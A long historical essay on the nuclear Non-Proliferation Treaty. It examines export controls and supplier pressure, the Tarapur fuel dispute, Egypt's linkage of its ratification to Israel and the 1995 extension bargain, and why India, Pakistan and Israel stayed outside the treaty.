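A country outside the treaty could buy the same reactor as a member and face fewer inspections. In a member country, inspectors followed uranium and plutonium through the whole nuclear industry. Outside the treaty, they saw only the imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it made. If the country then built a second reactor with its own engineers and uranium, inspectors had no right to enter it, so the country got the same electricity as a member and kept the option of a bomb. Even a government with no interest in a bomb might prefer this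 if it worried about industrial secrets, and Ducci had made this argument against ratification in Rome.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, reduces the choice to an inequality. A state joins if

a + d ≥ z − c

On the left, *a* is whatever the treaty's sponsors give the state for joining, and *d* is the harm they do to it if it stays out. On the right, *z* is the influence that nuclear weapons would give it over a rival, and *c* is what the weapons would cost to build. Losing nuclear trade is part of *d*. When outsiders could buy almost anything, *d* was close to zero, and arguably negative because they faced lighter inspections than members. Exporters could raise *d* by refusing to sell to outsiders or by making them accept the same inspections as members.

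The gap lasted longer than Verdier's account suggests. Verdier thinks the United States and the Soviet Union closed it themselves, by demanding full-scope safeguards from outsiders while the two countries still controlled the supply of nuclear fuel, which they did until 1977. But President Jimmy Carter approved fuel for India, which refused full-scope safeguards, in 1978 and 1980, and the main exporters had no common rule until 1992.

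### Closing the gap

Exporters first had to agree on what Article III covered. It restricted equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material but did not define the phrase, so a strict exporter could lose sales to a lax one. From 1971, fifteen actual or potential suppliers met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), they wanted a common reading "on a basis of fair commercial competition". In September 1974 the IAEA published their "trigger list" of items whose sale would trigger inspections. Buyers outside the treaty also had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, even one described as "peaceful", as India had described its test that May. They could not pass the goods on to another state outside the treaty unless it accepted inspections too.

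The Zangger Committee, as the group became known, did not close the gap. Its members still asked outsiders to accept inspections only on the items they bought and the material those items produced.

After India's test, seven exporters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London in 1975, in talks that grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Unlike the Zangger Committee, it could include France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty. But it worked by consensus, so its rules could go no further than France would accept. *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of new research on the treaty's origins, calls the result a lowest common denominator. The group's 1978 guidelines asked for particular caution in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make bomb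 material, but did not require full-scope safeguards. The group was then inactive until 1991.

Three governments went further on their own. From December 1976, Canada would sign new contracts only with non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the treaty or accepted full-scope safeguards. Australia, which has some of the world's largest uranium reserves, decided in 1977 that any customer without nuclear weapons must be a member of the treaty. In March 1978, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states after a transition of up to two years. The president could grant exceptions if Congress did not object.

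The NSG revived after the treaty's 1990 review conference, where a committee of members recommended that all exporters require full-scope safeguards. Soon after, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been secretly working on a bomb, partly with industrial equipment that the trigger lists did not cover. At Warsaw in 1992, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports and began to control such equipment too. The treaty's members endorsed the condition in 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty, and added that buyers should also have made a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

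The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted its rule too late to explain most of the treaty's membership. The rule also required buyers to accept inspections, so a state that accepted them under another agreement could still buy nuclear goods without joining the treaty.

### What weakened the pressure

Exporters were competing for a small number of buyers. According to Nicholas Miller, a reviewer in Gavin and colleagues, France and West Germany were challenging American and Soviet dominance of the market by the mid-1970s, offering sensitive technology and looser safeguards as "sweeteners". In the best-known case, West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil, which was then outside the treaty, less than two months after becoming a party itself. The Carter administration pressed West Germany to cancel the deal, but it resisted, for what Miller considers commercial reasons. By the end of the decade,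 both France and West Germany had largely accepted the American position on sensitive exports.

The United States had also helped to weaken its own hold on the fuel market. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium in centrifuges. The United States supported the project because it thought West Germany would then be more likely to sign the treaty. That support may have helped to win West Germany's signature, but Urenco also gave buyers another source of fuel.

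Long contracts protected existing customers from changes in export rules. Reactors run for decades and their owners want fuel contracts that last as long, so when an exporter changed its rules, it often still had contracts to honor. Both the 1992 rule and the 1995 endorsement applied only to new supply agreements.

A buyer that feared a cut-off could also try to make its own fuel. South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan built enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors could not enter at the time. Tighter export rules gave these countries more reason to become self-sufficient, which made later threats less effective.

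### Fuel for Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station looked like a good place to apply pressure because it ran on enriched uranium, which India did not make. The United States had promised to supply all the station needed. The American company General Electric built its two 210-megawatt reactors under a thirty-year agreement of 1963, and they entered commercial service in October 1969, according to Business India (1993).

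On 23 March 1978 the prime minister, Morarji Desai, told parliament that none of India's other nuclear power stations needed enriched uranium, because they were of different designs (Parliament of India, 1978). Even a complete cut-off of this fuel would therefore have threatened only one station.

The American government was also divided about imposing one. In January 1978 Carter promised the Indian parliament that the fuel would come, and his officials recommended a licence for 7.6 tonnes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued the licences, put off its decision, and Carter approved the shipment himself that spring. In 1980 the US Senate held hearings on two more applications, for about 38 tons. By then the new act's transition period had ended and India still refused full-scope safeguards, but Carter approved the fuel anyway. The House of Representatives voted to block it, but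 the Senate let it through by two votes.

Carter had reasons to keep supplying fuel. If the United States broke its contract, India could argue that its own promises had lapsed too, including its promise to admit inspectors to Tarapur. The solution was to find another seller. In October 1982 India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the United States had proposed in July that France take over the supply. French fuel arrived the following May. The United States had stopped supplying India, but Tarapur still had fuel, and India had not joined the treaty or accepted full-scope safeguards.

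An American embargo on spare parts caused severe problems at India's Tarapur plant, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* (2015) reports that 34 years of near-exclusion from nuclear trade hampered the country's civilian programme. But it also describes a largely home-grown industry, and a fuel cycle designed around India's thorium because uranium was scarce. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and in 2008 the NSG exempted it from the full-scope rule without requiring it to join the treaty.

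The pressure may have failed because it was half-hearted. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, written in the 1980s, argued that Washington was hardly using the controls attached to its exports, and that using them vigorously, together with India's other suppliers, might still keep the Indian programme peaceful. Nobody tried this at full strength while Tarapur's fuel was in dispute, so we can't rule out that stronger pressure would have worked. But India wanted to keep the nuclear option because of China, and it is hard to see how losing one power station could have outweighed that.

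### The evidence against the lever

Dane Swango, who studied the American diplomatic record, found no "common, shared understanding" during the negotiations that states were giving up the bomb in return for nuclear technology, although many accounts of the treaty describe it as that bargain. In the passages that O'Mahoney quotes, Swango also concludes that the United States was unwilling to use its fuel supplies to coerce states into joining. On this account, Washington gave up little by agreeing to Article IV, because it continued to decide whom to help according to its wider interests.

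Swango and O'Mahoney can both be right, because Swango's evidence is about how the treaty was designed and O'Mahoney's is about what happened after India's test, when the United States and Canada changed their policies. If Swango is right about the 1960s, Strauß was wrong to fear that Washington would withhold fuel from West Germany, but his fear could still have influenced the debate in Bonn.

A broader challenge comes from Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. If exporters rewarded membership, members should have won more agreements than similar states outside the treaty. Fuhrmann found very little support for this. Exporters mostly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and states hostile to a superpower. The dissertation from which the article grew, Fuhrmann's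 *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), gives these results for treaty membership:

| What the test counts | Effect of the buyer's membership |
|---|---|
| New agreements, 1950–2000 | Lower chance: 0.32 per cent a year for each pair of states, against 0.40 per cent for non-members |
| New agreements, 1970–1991 | No detectable effect |
| New agreements, 1992–2000 | Lower chance, but weak evidence |
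| Every year for 15 years after an agreement | Higher chance |

By comparison, a military alliance roughly doubled the chance of a new agreement, from 0.34 to 0.67 per cent. States pursuing nuclear weapons were also more likely to get an agreement, which is not what we would expect from a policy of rewarding restraint.

The finding on membership is less secure than the one on alliances, because it reverses in the last test. The dissertation calls that test's results "virtually identical" to the earlier ones, which is fair for the strategic factors but not for treaty membership. The last test is flawed, because it can attribute an agreement to membership even if the state signed it years before joining. Counting agreements also ignores their terms, so Canada's strict deal with South Korea and its looser one with Argentina would each count as one.

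O'Mahoney has a different objection, that data of this kind miss successful threats. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975, so their suppliers never had to cut them off, and neither country is counted as an outsider that lost its trade. States that stayed outside were more likely to be ones that exporters would supply anyway, or that could manage without them. Comparing members with these outsiders would make membership look less valuable than it was to the states that gave in.

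Verdier's theory faces a similar problem. If a threat always works, the sponsors never have to carry it out, so they could threaten any punishment without losing anything. To avoid this absurd result, Verdier assumes that a government often has to impose some expensive sanctions before others believe its threats. By this reasoning, punishing India might have been worthwhile as a warning to others even though India never gave in. But the Tarapur dispute became serious only in 1978, after Italy, South Korea and Japan had ratified, so it could have influenced only later decisions.

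O'Mahoney's objection explains why Fuhrmann might have missed an effect, but it does not prove that there was one. In the data, a threat that worked looks the same as one that nobody made. Evidence of an effect has to come from records of what governments said and did, such as the Canadian cabinet's decision on South Korea and Moro's explanation of Italy's vote. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies this way and finds that offers of nuclear technology were effective in persuading states to join.

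Using nuclear trade to attract members also spread nuclear skills. Fuhrmann's dissertation estimates that each additional agreement raised the rate at which states acquired nuclear weapons by 8 or 12 per cent, depending on how one dates the weapons programmes. Gibbons thinks such research overlooks the benefit of bringing states into the treaty, since membership gives a state more to lose if it later decides to build a bomb.

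Case studies can establish that the pressure worked on particular states, but not how often it worked. If it had worked almost everywhere, ratifications should have risen as the main exporters tightened their rules. Instead, ratifications fell between 1977 and 1991, although by then many of the states that were easiest to persuade had already joined.

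## Why did Egypt tie its ratification to Israel?

Egypt signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but said it would ratify only if Israel joined too, a kind of condition diplomats call linkage. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian diplomat who later became foreign minister, said in *Oral History Interview with Nabil Fahmy* (Elbahtimy, 2017) that Egypt named Israel because it was the other country with the potential to have a bomb. Egypt kept to its condition for more than twelve years, then ratified in February 1981 although Israel still had not joined.

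Egypt gave up little by signing. Gregory (1995), in *Egypt's Nuclear Program*, cites reports that Egypt had asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and China in 1967, and that both refused. The June 1967 war then deprived Egypt of its Suez Canal dues and Sinai oil wells, and left it with an army to rebuild. The BESA Center's *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018) calls the signature a tactical step by a country whose nuclear programme was stagnating anyway for lack of money. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Has Shown No Inclination to Enter Nuclear Race, Says Monitor Correspondent* reported at the time that a weapons programme would cost an estimated $400 million, which Cairo considered prohibitive.

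Signing let Egypt present itself as willing and Israel as the obstacle, while withholding ratification left it something to trade. But Egypt had no diplomatic relations with Israel, so it depended on the treaty's sponsors, above all the United States, to press Israel to join. They would do so only if they wanted Egypt's ratification badly enough to quarrel with Israel over it, which was unlikely because Egypt could not afford a bomb. Moscow had refused to ratify without West Germany, but nobody held up the treaty for Egypt. In February 1970 Israel told Washington that it had "no intention to sign", as the National Security Archive records, and by then the Nixon White House had decided to stop pressing Israel.

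### The reactor offer

In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, President Nixon visited the Middle East and offered power reactors to Egypt and Israel. His joint statement with Egyptian President Anwar Sadat, archived by the American Presidency Project, said the United States was prepared to sell Egypt reactors and fuel once the two governments had negotiated an agreement. Egypt could then expect substantial extra electricity by the early 1980s. Nixon made Israel a parallel promise.

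Congress reacted at once, and all 18 members of its joint committee on atomic energy signed a bill to let Congress veto such deals, according to JTA's *Congress Gets Bills for Nuclear Pacts with Egypt and Israel* (1974). Robert Byrd, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, doubted that safeguards would keep the reactors from military use. Critics pointed to India's nuclear test, but Kissinger replied that the reactor India had used had not been under the safeguards planned for Egypt and Israel (JTA's *Kissinger Defends Nuclear Know-how for Egypt, Says Safeguards Foolproof*). The veto bill became law in October.

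Egypt saw the talks as another way to constrain Israel's nuclear programme. It urged Washington to make the sale conditional on inspection of all Israel's nuclear facilities, including the reactor at Dimona, which Israel kept closed to the IAEA. Israel objected and the plan stalled. The Ford administration then stopped seeking inspection of Dimona, and in August 1976 both countries initialled identical agreements that did not require inspection of Israel's existing facilities. JTA's *Israel, Egypt Initial Nuclear Reactor Accords with the U.S* notes that Egypt had originally demanded this.

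The terms for the American reactors themselves were unusually strict. Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, listed them for the president in September 1976, in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*:

- The IAEA would inspect the American supplies, and the United States could step in with its own inspectors if it found the IAEA's work inadequate.
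- Neither country could use the supplies for any nuclear explosive.
- Any separation of plutonium from used fuel would take place outside both countries.
- The United States could take ownership of the plutonium.
- The fuel would be enriched to less than 20 per cent, well below weapons grade.

Scowcroft told Ford that the agreements posed no real risk of spreading weapons. He worried that Congress was considering a bill that favoured full-scope safeguards, which Israel would not accept. He listed as a mitigating factor that Egypt was outside the treaty because Israel refused to join. Tying its ratification to Israel had at least given Egypt an excuse that Washington accepted. The State Department wanted to submit the agreements to Congress immediately, but Ford chose not to send them that session.

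In 1979, after Congress had made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reported that Egypt seemed ready to accept the new conditions if Israel got no better terms later. Israel, it said, would probably keep resisting them because of its reactor at Dimona. Washington had linked its reactor deals with the two countries, so Israel's refusal was holding up Egypt's reactors. Vance proposed going ahead with Egypt alone. Carter agreed, and told him not to let Israel "or a few Congressmen" veto American action.

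Israel never received its reactors. Its part of the plan was "all but gone" by the end of the decade, according to *Signed, sealed but never delivered* (2018), a study based on American and Israeli archives.

### Why Sadat ratified

Egypt wanted nuclear power on a large scale. By 1981 its power ministry was aiming for eight plants, which would supply 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981). Egypt's parliament had recommended signing whatever international agreements were needed to get the equipment and fuel. In a 1995 paper that Gregory quotes, Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian ambassador who had helped to negotiate the treaty, attributed the decision to ratify to this interest in nuclear power and to a UN resolution of December 1980 in favour of a Middle East without nuclear weapons. It was the first such resolution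 that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, and Israel took part.

The timing supports Shaker's account of the reactors. A month after Egypt ratified, the American embassy in Cairo announced a nuclear cooperation agreement and said that the ratification had opened the way for it (Christian Science Monitor's *US permits sale to Egypt of 2 A-plants and fuel*). The two governments formally signed the agreement on 29 June.

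American law did not strictly require Egypt to join the treaty, since full-scope safeguards under another agreement would have been enough. Vance thought Egypt was ready to accept these safeguards, but Multinational Monitor reports that talks with the American manufacturer Westinghouse broke off in 1979 because Egypt refused the inspection terms. Either way, once Egypt was prepared to open all its plants to inspectors, it had little reason to stay outside the treaty. Membership would make the sale easier to defend in Congress, where Vance expected criticism of nuclear cooperation with non-members. It would also give Egypt access to suppliers such as Australia, which sold uranium only to members.

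The peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in March 1979 made it easier for Egypt to ratify the NPT. It reduced the danger of another war and, as Vance noted, raised Sadat's standing in the United States. It probably also encouraged hopes that Israel would join the NPT too. Fahmy said that Egypt ratified on the understanding that "the Americans would get the Israelis on board". If so, Sadat exchanged the linkage for a promise rather than simply dropping it. However, Fahmy was speaking 36 years later, and he did not say who had made the promise or in what words. He also recalled American officials telling him before the 1995 conference that they had promised only their best effort.

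Egypt's official explanation is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981) and the attached statement. The statement never names Israel. It says that Egypt is starting a nuclear power programme and expects help from countries with a nuclear industry, as Article IV promises. It criticises the superpowers for failing to disarm and says that Security Council Resolution 255 gives non-nuclear states no "genuine guarantee". It concludes that Egypt ratified because doing so served its vital interests "insofar as" the treaty curbed the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in the Middle East. That qualification was a weaker form of Egypt's earlier condition about Israel and had no legal effect.

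The letter also presents ratification as a contribution to a nuclear-free Middle East, so Egypt hoped that joining would strengthen its case for one. But it could have hoped for that in any year since 1968. The American export law and Egypt's reactor plans were new, so they better explain why it ratified when it did.

Egypt ratified the treaty but did not get the reactors. It invited bids for two large units in 1983, but the US Export-Import Bank refused the financing because it doubted that Egypt could repay. The government postponed construction after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and cancelled the tender the next year. Gregory finds that a shortage of money, weak political support and worries about safety mattered more than the export controls that Egyptian officials later blamed. Construction of Egypt's first nuclear power station began only in 2022, with Russia as the supplier.

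### The bargain of 1995

In 1974, Egypt and Iran proposed a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons, in which every state would renounce the weapons by treaty and accept inspection. In 1990 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons. Regional arms control talks began in 1992 as part of the Arab-Israeli peace process, but Fahmy, who led Egypt's delegation, said the Israelis would not discuss nuclear weapons there. In separate talks, he recalled, the team of Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, agreed to wording that would have committed Israel to the treaty reasonably soon after a regional peace. Within a week it was clear that Peres could not win support for this at home.

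The conference on extending the treaty opened in New York in April 1995. Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, told delegates that without Israel the treaty was "incapable of safeguarding the national security of Egypt" (JTA's *Is Egypt Bluffing on NPT?*). According to the Washington Institute, American officials had suggested that Israel make some statement of intent but accepted that it could not join yet.

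Fahmy, who was in New York for the whole conference, gives the most detailed Egyptian account of the bargaining. Egypt meant to vote against an indefinite extension, but Fahmy was sure the Americans had a majority without Egypt. Egypt had leverage only because the Americans then decided they wanted the extension adopted without a vote. Any member could prevent that by asking for a vote, and Fahmy believed several other unhappy states would then also have refused to vote yes.

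Egypt had meanwhile drafted a resolution that named Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, proposed adopting the extension without a vote but voting on Egypt's resolution. Egypt insisted on the same procedure for both. Albright then objected to naming Israel. Fahmy answered that an Egyptian text would always name Israel, but that the United States could submit its own with the other two depositary governments, Russia and Britain. To his surprise, they did. American diplomats also complained to Mubarak about the Egyptian delegation, but he had already approved its plans in a memo of about 15 pages and told it to carry on.

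The sponsors' text called on all states in the region, without naming Israel, to join the treaty and to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Middle East Peace and the NPT Extension Decision* (Steinberg, 1996) records that the members extended the treaty indefinitely by acclamation on 11 May. They adopted the resolution as part of the same package. The extension decision referred only to majority support, which let Egypt state afterwards that it was not part of that majority.

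Some Egyptian delegates thought they had achieved a lot. Fahmy disagreed, and reported to Cairo that Egypt had got something out of "a very bad hand". The resolution set no deadline and did not bind Israel. Egypt had also used up its best opportunity, because the members would never again have to decide whether to extend the treaty.

### Waiting for a conference

Egypt could still threaten to block the review conferences, which adopt their final documents by consensus. In 2000 Fahmy warned that he would do so. That year's final document named Israel, and Fahmy said the Americans accepted this because they wanted support for pressure on Iraq. In 2010 the members reached agreement only after accepting Egypt's plan for a 2012 conference on the zone (Ploughshares' *Egypt's Nuclear Dimension*).

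Finland agreed to host the conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but in November 2012 the United States announced that it would not take place. Israel had not agreed to attend. In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a Geneva meeting held to prepare for the treaty's 2015 review conference, in protest. Israeli and Arab diplomats then held several rounds of informal talks in Switzerland but did not agree on an agenda. At the 2015 review conference the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a draft that set a deadline for the Middle East conference, and the review ended without a final document.

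The Arab states turned to the UN General Assembly, where they could win by majority vote. In 2018 the Assembly called for a yearly conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which first met in November 2019. Israel and the United States stayed away. The states that came adopted a declaration committing them to negotiate a binding treaty. *A roadmap for a WMD-free Middle East* (Aboul-Enein, 2026) argues that the new forum keeps the zone under discussion without depending on consensus at the review conferences. But because the forum doesn't depend on that consensus, Egypt cannot use its vote there to extract anything from Washington.

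Other Arab governments may care less about the zone than Egypt does. *Narratives of the Middle East WMD-Free Zone* (Sabet, 2023) draws on interviews with 38 officials and experts from Arab countries and the Arab League. The interviewees consistently supported the zone, but few outside Egypt called it a top priority for their governments, and some doubted that the current approach could bring Israel in. In 2026 Israel still had not joined the treaty, the zone did not exist, and the treaty members' review conference had deadlocked over Iran.

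Tying ratification to Israel therefore failed in its main purpose. It did not change Israel's position between 1968 and 1981, and the closest Israel came to a concession, the wording agreed with Peres's team, was long after Egypt had dropped the condition. Egypt got more from a few weeks of bargaining as a member in 1995 than from twelve years of withholding its ratification, because the Americans needed its consent in 1995 and had managed without it before. But joining also weakened Egypt's bargaining position with Israel. Fahmy recalled that when he asked Richard Perle, a former American defence official, about getting Israel to join, Perle asked why it should when Egypt already had.

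## Why did India, Pakistan and Israel never join?

The treaty's sponsors had something to bargain with in the late 1960s, before India, Pakistan or Israel had tested a bomb. Egypt had little to offer Israel in return for joining the treaty, but the United States had aircraft that Israel badly wanted. India wanted protection against China's nuclear weapons, and only the superpowers could provide it. Pakistan said it would sign if India did.

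### Phantom jets and a signature

In 1968 Israel was negotiating to buy F-4 Phantoms, advanced American fighter jets. American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign the treaty, according to Cohen and Burr's *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006). They were probably too late. Israel already had a nuclear device by 1967, according to a National Security Archive document collection also titled *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). In January 1968 the State Department still thought that Israel had not started a weapons programme.

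Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, so it could not easily explain a refusal to sign. In September 1968 its deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, told Rusk that he personally expected Israel to sign sooner or later. Rusk then advised President Johnson to use the Phantom jets as leverage. The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, anticipated this and sent word on 28 October that he understood the aircraft talks would begin without any link to the treaty (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, 1968).

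Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense, led the American side. He proposed selling Israel the jets only if it agreed in writing to sign and ratify the treaty, to make no nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, and to let Americans inspect specified sites twice a year.

The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* describes Warnke's talks that November with Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador and a future prime minister. Israel would not accept any check on its promise. After a tense session on 8 November, Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, and within days Warnke had orders to drop the memorandum he had drafted.

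Warnke still tried to find out what Israel meant by its promise not to introduce nuclear weapons. Rabin argued that a country introduced them only when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having them. Warnke replied that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it, and that possessing a weapon counted as introducing it. They settled for an exchange of letters in which each government kept its own definition. Israel repeated its promise, agreed not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, and got the Phantoms without signing the treaty.

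### Nixon and Meir

The talks convinced Warnke that Israel was already a nuclear power in practice. He stayed on briefly under President Nixon, and in February 1969 he urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel. In April Kissinger ordered a secret study of the options, National Security Study Memorandum 40. Burr and Cohen (2014), who published it with the agencies' replies, show that officials agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its weapons programme. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion and get tougher if that failed, while the Pentagon wanted to make firm demands from the start. Ralph Earle, a Pentagon official, drafted a bargain in which Israel would halt certain nuclear and missile work and eventually sign, and the United States would promise steady military aid.

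David Packard, Laird's deputy, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. Nixon let his officials question Rabin but would not let them threaten to hold back the Phantoms. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, asked Rabin about the treaty, about missiles and about whether "introducing" nuclear weapons meant possessing them. Rabin deferred the questions to Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit to Washington in September.

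Nixon and Meir spoke alone on 26 September 1969. Historians have found no record of what they agreed, so they have had to work it out from what happened next. The documents establish the following:

- In October Rabin said that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the treaty after its election.
- In November Kissinger told Nixon that Israel's assurances gave the administration a "rationale for standing down".
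- On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel did not intend to sign.
- The White House then ended the annual American visits to the Dimona reactor, without telling lower-level officials.

From this, historians infer that Meir promised not to test or announce a bomb and that Nixon promised to stop pressing Israel. The inference is very likely right, since both governments behaved that way afterwards, but nobody knows the actual terms. Nixon's reasons are even less certain. Kissinger wrote in a draft memorandum of July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and suggested that keeping the bomb secret might be what the United States really wanted. Burr and Cohen could not establish whether Nixon ever saw the memorandum.

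Kissinger also thought he could obtain the treaty's main obligation privately, by getting Israel to say that it would remain a non-nuclear state "as defined in the NPT". But the treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Israel could truthfully give that assurance however many untested bombs it had.

Withholding the Phantoms might not have worked. Israel needed the aircraft, but it had already done most of the work on a bomb, and State Department officials doubted that anything short of a showdown would stop it. In July Kissinger thought Israel might sign the treaty because loopholes would let it continue weapons research. A signature on that basis would have done little to restrain Israel.

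### India asks for a guarantee

China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. President Johnson responded by promising strong American support to any non-nuclear country that faced nuclear blackmail. But India's ambassador in Washington, B. K. Nehru, said that his country's nonalignment ruled out a firm defence agreement with the United States, according to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001). India needed a promise that did not make it anyone's ally, and in December its prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, raised the idea of a guarantee from the nuclear powers for all non-nuclear countries.

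American officials were more willing to help India in a crisis than to sign a promise to do so. In February 1965 Rusk sent word that the United States would not "stand by and watch India be threatened with nuclear destruction". The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a joint guarantee with the Soviet Union. According to a note to Foster's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they also wanted any talks with India to avoid alienating Pakistan. In July 1966 Rusk advised against "dramatic steps" to discourage an Indian bomb, and Johnson agreed. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (2014) attributes this caution to South Asia's low priority in Washington and to American officials' belief that India would eventually build a bomb anyway.

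In April 1967 Indira Gandhi, who had succeeded Shastri the year before, sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. Jha (1967), in *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, set out what he had asked the Americans for. The guarantee should:

- cover nuclear blackmail as well as attack;
- come from as many nuclear powers as possible, and at least from the United States and the Soviet Union;
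- take effect as soon as a threat began to develop;
- lead to immediate action under Article 51 of the UN Charter, before the Security Council considered the matter;
- apply "regardless of the merits of the dispute".

The last condition would have required the superpowers to protect India even in a dispute in which they thought India was wrong.

The Soviets had already given India a draft declaration, which they revised to meet two Indian criticisms. But the new version mentioned the non-proliferation treaty, and it said only that the permanent members of the Security Council "will have to act immediately", not that the Soviet Union would. Jha combined the Soviet and American drafts into a text in which the United States would promise to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat. The Soviets rejected it without giving specific objections. Rusk wanted to avoid any commitment that needed new Senate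 approval.

Jha reported to Gandhi that neither superpower was likely to accept a legal commitment beyond the UN Charter. He noted that the more countries a guarantee covered, the weaker it would have to be. He was sure that both superpowers would help India against a Chinese nuclear attack in the near future, "guarantee or no guarantee". But he warned that a government could always find an excuse to delay if the politics had changed.

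India's basic difficulty with the assurances was that it expected to live next to a nuclear-armed China for decades, and the goodwill Jha was counting on might not last. A promise to every non-nuclear country, like the one in Resolution 255, would be too vague to replace a bomb, while a firm alliance would end India's nonalignment.

Some people have doubted that India really wanted a guarantee. In April 1968 Gandhi told the Canadian high commissioner that Jha had gone only to find out what Shastri had discussed, because Shastri had left no records. The U.S. State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968) also reports her saying that her policy was not to rely on anyone's promises. *Frontline* also questions India's interest, partly on the grounds that India never offered its own text. Both accounts are hard to accept because, according to Jha's report,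 he presented a detailed list of conditions and a draft, though he called the draft personal. Gandhi may have been playing down a failed mission.

### India's case against the treaty

By April 1968 India had stopped looking for better terms. Azim Husain, its disarmament negotiator, assumed in a secret note that India would not sign, and advised the government on how to explain this at the UN (Husain, 1968, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*). He listed four public objections: that the treaty let the nuclear powers go on building weapons, had no real link to disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear work and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb.

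Husain did not think all of these were good arguments. He called the first "purely tactical", because most governments understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new countries. He thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions could not be defended scientifically. He wanted to mention unequal inspections only lightly, because pressing the point would mainly embarrass Moscow.

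He also advised India not to propose amendments, because winning them might commit it to signing. It should avoid saying too much about China, because the nuclear powers might respond with stronger assurances and remove India's stated reason for refusing, and alarm at home might increase demands for a bomb. India was now trying to avoid being offered the kind of guarantee Jha had sought on his mission a year earlier.

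*NPT@50*, a study of these papers by the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes that India used idealistic language to cover a decision based on national interest. The papers show that India had made its decision before the UN debate, but not that its complaint about inequality was insincere. Senior officials rejected some of Husain's doubts and kept the objection he had called tactical. Sarabhai, the atomic energy chief, opposed a nuclear explosives programme but complained privately to the Americans about the same inequality. Inequality was also a security problem for India, because the treaty recognised China as a nuclear power and would have forbidden India to match it.

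India wanted to remain free to decide later whether to build nuclear weapons, but it did not have a bomb nearly ready. R. Jaipal, an Indian foreign ministry official, told the Canadians in April 1968 that he had looked into the atomic energy programme and found nothing that could quickly be turned to weapons. Only three weeks earlier, the Canadians had been fairly confident that India would eventually sign. An earlier and firmer security guarantee might have changed the outcome, but neither superpower was willing to give one.

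### Pakistan's condition

American diplomats urged Pakistan not to let India decide for it. According to the National Security Archive, they learned from Japanese colleagues in April 1968 that Pakistan would definitely not sign unless India did. The condition fairly reflected Pakistan's problem at the time, since joining alone would have meant giving up the option of building a bomb while its larger rival kept it.

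Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons, two years before India's test. After that, Pakistan's condition also gave cover to its own weapons programme.

Pakistan proposed several agreements to India, including a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, a joint test ban and simultaneous signature of the treaty. A Pakistani spokesman quoted by Sikh Heritage Education complained that India had not responded to any of seven proposals. India had a clear reason to ignore them, because an agreement with Pakistan would not have constrained China. Pakistan could therefore make the offers with little risk that India would accept. The same spokesman denied that Pakistan intended to make nuclear weapons, so it is hard to judge whether Pakistan would have kept its side of a deal.

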